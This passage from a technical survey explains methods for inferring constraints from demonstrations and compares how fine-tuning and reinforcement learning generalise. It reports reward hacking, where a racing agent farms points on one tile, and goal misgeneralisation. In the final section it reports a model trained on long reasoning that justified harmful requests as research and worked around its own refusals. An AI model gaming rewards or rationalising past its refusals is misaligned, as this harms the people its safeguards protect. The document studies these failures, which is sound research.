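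or zero if any demonstration breaks a constraint. Because the reward is fixed, a constraint can raise this probability only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probable trips among those nobody took.

The algorithm adds constraints one at a time:

1. Calculate how often somebody following the stated reward would enter each state, take each action or encounter each feature, such as a type of floor.
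2. Of those that appear in no demonstration, forbid the one that the largest share of trips would include.
3. Recalculate with the new constraint in place, and repeat.
4. Stop when the next constraint would hardly reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions.

Choosing one constraint at a time may miss the best combination, but the chosen set always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

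For the delivery robot, there are only two routes to consider forbidding:

| Forbidden | Probability of one corridor trip | Probability of all ten | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 2.13 |
| Outdoor path | 0.12 | 1 in 1.7 billion | 2.13 |
| Laboratory | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first round forbids the laboratory. The ten trips are about a billion times more likely under this constraint than under no constraint. Forbidding the outdoor path as well would reduce the divergence by only 0.05. Scobee and Sastry got good results by stopping when the reduction was 0.1 or less, and with that threshold the laboratory is the only place forbidden.

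If a pallet then blocks the corridor, the robot goes outdoors, a choice that neither the stated reward nor the demonstrations alone would have led to. It also goes outdoors in snow, when a penalty on entering the laboratory would have to exceed 13 to have the same effect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a general example. A penalty and a constraint may explain the same demonstrations equally well, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh only the penalty.

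Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had inferred the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, so it probably captured what the volunteers wanted fairly well. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it also marked three squares of empty floor as forbidden.

### Constraints as neural networks

Continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, can't be checked one by one. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a network to output nearly 1 for allowed states and actions and nearly 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between teaching an agent to earn as much of the stated reward as it can under the current constraints and updating the network. Each update raises the network's output for what the demonstrators did and lowers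 it for what the agent did, so the network learns to forbid ways of earning reward that the demonstrators avoided. An extra term penalizes the network for forbidding more than it needs to.

In one of their tests, the reward was hackable. The agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile. An agent trained on the reward alone kept stepping on and off one tile, which earned more than driving laps. An agent that also had constraints inferred from demonstrations of proper laps earned about as much as the demonstrator and rarely broke the constraints.

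Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on five simulated robots and two motorway driving tasks. The robots had to stay on one side of a line. The cars had to keep below 40 metres per second or at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The researchers chose these rules themselves and trained agents to demonstrate them, because nobody knows exactly which rules real drivers follow. The table shows how often agents broke the true rule in 100 test runs:

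| Task | Anwar and colleagues | GACL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 100% | 39% |
| Walking robot | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Swimming robot | 88% | 42% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 31% | 14% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 41% | 19% | 31% |

GACL turns the network's output into a penalty on the reward. It broke the motorway rules least often but earned far less reward than the other methods. VICRL, the benchmark's own method, learns a distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate, which makes the agent more cautious. These violation rates are high for such simple rules, especially since the stated reward was correct and the demonstrations obeyed the rules. When the researchers included some demonstrations that broke the rules, every method did worse. Anwar and colleagues' method did best, though its performance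 dropped sharply when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations.

In all these methods, the agent practises under constraints that are still incomplete, so it may break the real rules while learning. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this by having the agent practise only in a model of how the environment responds to actions, which their program learns from the demonstrations. The program then makes small random changes to short stretches of the expert's behaviour. If the model predicts that a changed version would earn more reward than the original, including later reward, the program treats it as probably forbidden. They prove that this inference is correct when the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, because an optimal expert would have taken any better option that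 the rules allowed.

On four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas inferred by the new method overlapped the true ones by 71% on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE, the main earlier method that learns from fixed recordings. Overlap is the area common to both divided by the area covered by either. On five simulated robots, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also had 200,000 recorded steps from agents that might have broken the rules. However, the new method earned less reward on three of the five robots.

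### Rules for a different robot

A rule such as a speed limit applies to every vehicle, so a designer might hope to infer it from one robot's demonstrations and reuse it for others. Anwar and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. They transferred the inferred constraints to the same robot with two legs disabled, and to a simple rolling robot that was instead rewarded for moving in a circle. Both performed about as well as experts. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without constraints.

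Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that, under idealised conditions, these methods infer the set of states from which breaking the rule is unavoidable. This set can be larger than the set of states that break the rule, and it may not suit a robot with a different stopping distance. Suppose the rule is not to fall down a staircase, and the demonstrating robot needs 2 metres to stop at normal speed. It never comes closer than that, so the inferred constraint forbids the last 2 metres of floor as well as the stairs. A robot that can stop instantly would keep 2 metres away unnecessarily. One that needs 3 metres to stop would have to start braking 5 metres from the stairs, rather than 3, to avoid the forbidden floor.

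They simulated two cars avoiding a round obstacle and inferred a constraint from about 200 demonstrations of each. As expected, the constraint inferred from the less agile car covered a larger area. They point out that earlier experiments mostly used agile robots, for which the two sets are nearly the same. One remedy they suggest is to infer constraints from several robots with different abilities and forbid only the states that all of those constraints forbid.

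### Rules with exceptions

A single recording of somebody hurrying through the laboratory would stop Scobee and Sastry's algorithm from ever forbidding it. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, therefore infer soft constraints, which need to hold only on average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \beta.$$

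Here $c$ is a learned cost and $\beta$ is the limit on its average. The method repeatedly trains a policy within this limit, then adjusts $c$ to raise the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within $\beta$. On four small tasks, the mean squared error of the inferred constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method, though their method may have needed more tuning for these tasks.

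An average doesn't specify when exceptions are acceptable. Suppose the staff cut through the laboratory on one trip in 20, and the designer allows the robot to do the same. The shortcut saves two minutes on an ordinary day and five when a pallet blocks the corridor. If the corridor is blocked on one trip in 20, the robot earns the most reward by cutting through the laboratory on exactly those trips. This is what the designer wants if the staff took the shortcut for the same reason, but not if they were just careless.

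*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia et al., 2021) treats a soft constraint as a penalty and infers its size from demonstrations, holding the stated reward fixed. This allows exceptions when enough is at stake, such as speeding in an emergency, but the penalty may be too small in a new situation.

Their agent weighs the goal against the rules using a psychological model of human decisions. In this model, attention switches at random between the two considerations, and preferences build up until the agent chooses an action. Suppose a policy that ignores the rules gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and one that respects them gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two policies gives the second action a probability of 1/3, so that action can never be the most likely choice. People often favour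 such compromises, and the psychological model can reproduce this. In 100 simulated grid worlds, the agent took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than one using a weighted average. However, the demonstrators were all programs, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent makes the trade-offs people would.

### False rules and missed rules

The billion-to-one odds compare a forbidden laboratory with an allowed one on the assumption that the written reward is right, so they are not evidence that it is. The staff would make the same ten trips if they found the corridor pleasant or had never heard of the short cut, and the algorithm would forbid the laboratory in both cases. When a reward and the demonstrations disagree, methods designed for conflicting sources can become less certain, but this algorithm can only add a rule.

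Suppose the short cut is a canteen that takes 3 minutes, and the staff avoid it because they dislike squeezing past people as much as 2 extra minutes of travel. The written reward omits this dislike, so ten corridor trips favour a ban on the canteen by about 350,000 to one. When the corridor is blocked, the staff would go through the canteen, which is equivalent to 5 minutes for them, but the robot has inferred a ban from their mild dislike and goes outdoors, which is equivalent to 7.

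Poor demonstrations can have the same effect. If the staff always chat for a minute before leaving, they give up a point each time, and the algorithm may infer that leaving promptly is forbidden. Gaurav and colleagues think their own method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would also find constraints under which those demonstrations were optimal, but they didn't test this.

The algorithm can also mistake a route that nobody needed for a forbidden one. None of the ten recorded trips uses the outdoor path, so forbidding it makes them 1.6 times as probable, and only the stopping threshold prevents the algorithm from forbidding it. With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm would forbid the outdoor path too, and the robot would have no permitted route when the corridor was blocked. In Scobee and Sastry's grid-world tests, lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and additional demonstrations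 produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the demonstrations closely and still contain many false constraints.

The threshold also makes the algorithm miss real rules. Suppose robots may not cross the server room, a route that takes 10 minutes. Hardly anyone would go that way even if it were allowed, so forbidding it makes each corridor trip only about 0.2% more probable, too small an increase for the algorithm to add the rule. If a pallet then blocks the corridor when snow has slowed the outdoor trip to 15 minutes, the robot goes through the server room. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a forbidden diagonal move in their grid world for the same reason.

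Even when the algorithm has found a real rule, the demonstrations may not show how far it extends. "Stay out of this laboratory", "stay out of all laboratories" and "don't use doors that need a key card" fit the ten trips equally well if they all rule out the same short cut. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Here that favours the first rule, so the robot would still be allowed to enter a laboratory in the next building.

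Better-chosen demonstrations can settle some of these questions. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) lets the learner choose where each new demonstration starts and finishes, based on what it has inferred so far. In simulations and on real hardware, this identified constraints more accurately than choosing at random. In the delivery building, the robot might learn most by asking for a trip with the corridor blocked. If the staff member went outdoors, the robot would at least know that the outdoor path was allowed.

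## Tests of robustness under new conditions

Recording a trip with the corridor blocked helps only if somebody thinks of blocked corridors in advance. Researchers train agents under one set of conditions and test them under another to see how they handle changes that were not in their training.

### The claim that started the debate

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared further supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of an open model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and used the same amount of computation.

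In the first task, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values, using each card once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a jack, a six and two fours, $10+6+4+4$ is correct under the training rule. Under the new rule the same sum is 25, and one correct answer is $4\times(11-6)+4$.

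In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trained with compass commands such as "north" and then had to use commands such as "left". In other tests, the rules stayed the same but the images changed. The model saw red cards after training on black ones, or streets in other cities after training in New York.

| Change after training | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
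|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, with images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Commands, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Commands, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The two rows on commands count single steps, and the others count whole problems or routes. The new card colour is only an unseen situation, while the other changes alter how the environment works. The table also shows that stronger optimisation can reduce robustness, as more training on correct demonstrations lowered accuracy on the new text commands from 81% to 1%.

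Every reinforcement learning run in the table started from a fine-tuned model. When Chu and colleagues skipped fine-tuning in the text card game, every run failed, because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to score. The table therefore compares more demonstrations with demonstrations followed by reward. When the model had been fine-tuned for too long, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance on the new card values, and it kept applying the old rule.

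The model could also read the checker's comments and try again. Reinforcement learning improved success on the new card values by 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round and the same amount of computation. Most of the benefit in that test therefore depended on the chance to retry.

### Instructions that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" on a small grid with one box. In one test, the prompt replaced these commands with the numbers 1 to 4, and a fine-tuned Qwen model solved none of the puzzles.

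They then gave the model the same prompt but accepted only the old words as moves, and it solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still solve them, but it ignored the instruction about commands. That instruction had been identical in every demonstration, so the model could predict all the answers without using it.

The remedy was to vary the instruction. For each demonstration, Lin and colleagues picked four random words to stand for the four directions and stated their meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried demonstrations that included worked reasoning before the answer. These are the results for the Qwen model:

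| Training | Original puzzles | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Face cards worth 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Brief fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

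This is good evidence that the choice of demonstrations caused the collapse and that fine-tuning doesn't have to cause it. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations can replace reward, because the worked reasoning came from another model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. In Sokoban, the reward was also partly based on demonstrations, since it gave a point for matching a search program's move.

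The reinforcement learning baseline was also sometimes poor. With a Llama model, it solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, so its low scores on harder ones are little evidence about generalisation. On card problems with five cards instead of four, the same Llama model did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with the best demonstrations (23%). For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the version with the best average on the tests themselves, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

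### Stopping too early

A second reply concerns the length of training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little in other subjects, as earlier studies had found. They then trained the model for eight passes, or 640 steps, and tested it along the way.

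| Test | Before training | Step 20 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.8% | 68.2% | 95.1% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

By step 20, the average programming answer had grown from 765 tokens to 14,600, and much of the text followed unproductive approaches. The model seems to have learned to match the length of the demonstrations before it learned the kind of reasoning they contained. Later its answers became somewhat shorter and much more accurate.

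For a fixed number of training steps, repeating a small set of examples helped more than using a larger set once. With small batches, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 52% in programming, compared with 45% for one pass through 20,000. But with twice as many passes and a high, constant learning rate, performance eventually fell in most subjects, including mathematics.

Recovery also depended on the data and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the programming score to 20%. Training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the score to 44% even though they contained no programming, which suggests that the model had learned general habits such as checking and backtracking. A model with 1.7 billion parameters ended slightly worse at mathematics and programming than it began.

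Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of updates, without demonstrations. Its best versions scored 44% in programming and 51% in science, well below fine-tuning, but followed instructions about as well. However, fine-tuning learned from a larger model's solutions, while reinforcement learning had only the model's own attempts. The total computation also differed, and they don't claim a general advantage for fine-tuning. They didn't test combining the two methods.

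All these tests keep the rules fixed and change the subject matter, so they measure how well a model performs in unseen situations. They don't show whether longer training would have kept Chu and colleagues' model from failing when the value of a jack changed.

### Matching the amount of data

The most careful reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined whether fine-tuning generalizes worse because it sees fewer solutions to each problem. Reinforcement learning usually tries each problem several times (eight in their experiment), while fine-tuning often gets one solution per problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning. Its average score rose from 33.8 before training to 43.8 after reinforcement learning.

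For fine-tuning, they took solutions from a stronger model, from the model that had just been through reinforcement learning, or from both:

| Source of the solutions | One correct answer per problem | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Reward-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% reward-trained, 10% stronger | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The best mixture with one answer per problem, 70% to 30%, scored 40.1. The larger sets matched the reinforcement learning run in how many right and wrong answers each problem had, so about 98,000 of their examples ended in a wrong answer. These examples did surprisingly little harm, and replacing about 10,000 of them with right solutions didn't raise the score. Two language models judged most of the steps in a sample of the wrong solutions to be correct.

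The final lead of 0.6 points over reinforcement learning is about one standard error and comes from one training run per method, so the two methods are best treated as tied.

A larger qualification is that the training data already depended on reward, since nine in ten examples in the best mixture came from the reward-trained model. Training on 138,000 of the stronger model's solutions alone gave only 36.7. Hou and colleagues have shown that fine-tuning can pass on most of what reinforcement learning produced, which is useful because fine-tuning is simpler to run, but they haven't shown that demonstrations made without reward could have produced the same ability.

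MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the difference in average score between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on one answer per problem from the stronger model. On MMLU-Pro, the fine-tuned model scored 1.1% and the reward-trained one 45.7%. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would give roughly 10%. The fine-tuned model probably scored lower than that because the grader often couldn't find an answer in the form it expected. Part of the reward-trained model's advantage in new subjects may therefore come from giving answers in the expected form more often, rather than from better reasoning.

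### Why reward training might transfer

Hou and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts covering more ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each solution. One reward-trained solution per problem covered 101 methods, and eight solutions per problem covered 132. Separately, they removed solutions that used rarer methods. A model trained on the remaining solutions used those methods less on MMLU-Pro and solved fewer questions with them.

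Reinforcement learning also concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, since a model learns nothing from those it always or never solves. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of the advantage to this, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning data similarly. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that dropping problems reinforcement learning had never solved gave better scores outside mathematics, even though the set was smaller.

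A third possibility is that models learn from reward when to revise an answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, note that fine-tuned models readily write "Let me recheck" but seldom correct anything. In one study they cite, models fixed 3–5% of their wrong answers regardless of the share of corrections in the demonstrations. They argue that the imitation objective is spread over every token, so if a solution has 300 tokens and the decision to accept it counts as one, the decision makes up a tiny part of the objective. A reward for the final answer, by contrast, gives the decision and the solution the same score. Zhao and colleagues tested this only on arithmetic, but it would explain why Chu and colleagues' model gained so much from the chance to retry.

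### Robots with new objects and starting positions

Robot experiments can separate some of these factors because a simulator can supply reward while people supply demonstrations. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, robots trained only to imitate real demonstrations succeeded on average 9% of the time with one robot model and 27% with the other. Adding simulated demonstrations raised these averages by 31 and 19 percentage points, and reinforcement learning raised them by a further 24 and 20 points.

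The researchers tested robustness on a pick-and-place task with the second robot model. Under familiar conditions, success was 72% with real demonstrations, 69% with simulated ones added and 81% with reinforcement learning as well. With 64 trials each, these figures are close enough for a fair comparison of robustness. They then swapped in new kinds of object, or started the arm from positions outside the training range. The robot trained only by cloning real demonstrations did much worse under both changes. Adding simulated demonstrations helped, and adding reinforcement learning as well gave the highest success and the smallest drop.

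An unfamiliar starting position is a new state. A new object can also change the environment, since it may slip or roll differently when the robot grips it.

More varied images can't easily explain the full method's advantage. Shi and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator that chose randomly from 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds, and it succeeded in 11% of real trials. They trained another on the real demonstrations plus 1,000 versions with an altered appearance, and it succeeded 67% of the time under familiar conditions. Practising in the simulator seems to have taught the robot how to recover from its own errors, which it couldn't learn from images of successful runs.

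A reward can also come from the demonstrations themselves. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, first cloned a policy and trained a second network to predict what a simulated robot's camera would see after a series of actions. The policy then practised inside those predictions, with the reward

$$R=-\sum_t\big[\lambda_1\,L_1(\hat o_t,o_t)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat o_t,o_t)\big].$$

Here $\hat o_t$ is a predicted image and $o_t$ is the matching image from a successful demonstration. $L_1$ compares them pixel by pixel, LPIPS measures how different they would look to a person, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The objective also keeps a small imitation term. After fewer than 400 steps of this training, the policy outperformed one trained by behavior cloning for 150,000 steps. Li and colleagues report that it also handled disturbances better.

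This reward contains no information about the goal beyond what the demonstrations show. It would help the delivery robot get back to the middle of the corridor after a bump. But if a pallet blocked the corridor, the reward would penalize taking the outdoor path, because the view along it looks nothing like the recordings.

Reward training doesn't guarantee robustness to disturbances either. Salimans and Chen's agent for Montezuma's Revenge, for example, lost most of its score when testers made it repeat some of its actions.

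### Which comparisons isolate mixing

An experiment can measure the effect of combining the two sources only if it tests imitation alone, reward alone and both together under the same change in conditions. Most of these studies leave out at least one of these three tests.

| Experiment | Change | Imitation alone | Reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, text cards | Rule | Yes | Yes, but it never learned the task | Yes |
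| Lin and colleagues | Instructions, difficulty | Yes, partly with reward-trained reasoning | No | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | Subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Subject | Mostly reward-trained solutions | Yes | No |
| Shi and colleagues, pick and place | Objects, starting position | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, BC-SAC | Unseen traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two experiments in the table test reward alone, demonstrations alone and the combination. In the card game, the combination did better under the new rule than either part, but reward alone failed because of the form of the model's answers, so the result is weak evidence about how reward affects generalisation. The driving experiment is a better test, and the combination had the fewest failures in the hardest traffic. That traffic came from the same city and followed the same rules as the training data, so the result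 supports a benefit in unseen situations but doesn't show whether combining helps when the environment changes.

None of these experiments deliberately gave the agent a wrong reward. *Correlated Proxies* provides better evidence about robustness to flawed rewards, because it found that staying close to a cloned policy limited the damage they caused.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail under new conditions while remaining competent. Suppose the designer has repaired the delivery robot's reward so that it penalises entering the laboratory and gives reward only when a parcel reaches the person named on its label. Throughout training, the recipient works in the office at the far end of the corridor, so the robot can earn full reward either by reading the label or by always driving to the far end. If the recipient then moves to a room halfway along, a robot that learned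 to drive to the far end will travel smoothly past the new room and leave the parcel in an empty office.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward learns to pursue something that merely coincided with that reward during training. It differs from reward hacking because the reward function would correctly give the agent nothing for reaching the wrong goal. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

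Demonstrations help the robot tell the two goals apart only if they include situations where the goals call for different actions. Ten recordings of trips to the far office fit both goals, and so does the reward from practice in the same building. Combining the recordings with the reward doesn't help, because neither covers such a situation.

Now suppose that one recording in 20 shows a delivery to a different room. The best a clone can do without reading the label is to go to the far office 95% of the time. Its average score is then

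$$0.95\log 0.95+0.05\log 0.05\approx-0.20,$$

while a clone that reads the label can score 0. With one exception in 1,000 recordings, the difference shrinks to about 0.008, and training may barely respond to it. Variation in the reward training would also help, since a robot that always drove to the far office would miss one delivery in 20. The designer could use whichever source is easier to vary. If moving people between offices is impractical, recordings from other buildings could supply the variety.

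Lin and colleagues' experiment is a close parallel in language models. Every demonstration used the word "up", so a model could match the demonstrations either by obeying the prompt or by repeating a familiar word. When the demonstrations used random words instead, repeating a familiar word no longer worked, and success with numbered commands rose from 0% to 89%.

The card results show that varying the demonstrations can help only within a narrow range. The varied demonstrations gave face cards several values, none above 10. When these demonstrations contained only answers, the Qwen model solved about 70% of problems in which face cards were worth 5 or 7, but only 7% when they were worth 11 to 13. With worked reasoning in the demonstrations, it solved 86% of the 11-to-13 problems, even without varied instructions. This is probably because each written solution includes the cards' values before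 using them, so the demonstration contains the reason for the answer.

The designer can remove a coincidence only after suspecting it, as with the cup that always stood beside a bowl. In a real building, the far office may also be the only one with a green door, or the only one whose occupant receives large parcels. Moving that person to another room separates the label from the location, but the label is still linked to large parcels.

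### Conduct that nobody demonstrated

Tests of skill can miss changes in how a model behaves. Ren and colleagues gave their models harmful requests before and after training on mathematics. The original model complied with 20.0% of them, and the one trained on long worked solutions complied with 53.7%. The solutions were correct and had nothing to do with harmful requests, so the problem was the lack of any training to keep refusing them.

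The long reasoning appears to be responsible. A model trained on only the final written solutions to the same problems complied with 23.3% of the requests. After training on the full reasoning, the model often began with a warning, justified the request as education or research, and then answered it. Such self-justification appeared in 67% of its responses, compared with 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and had come to treat its own refusal as one.
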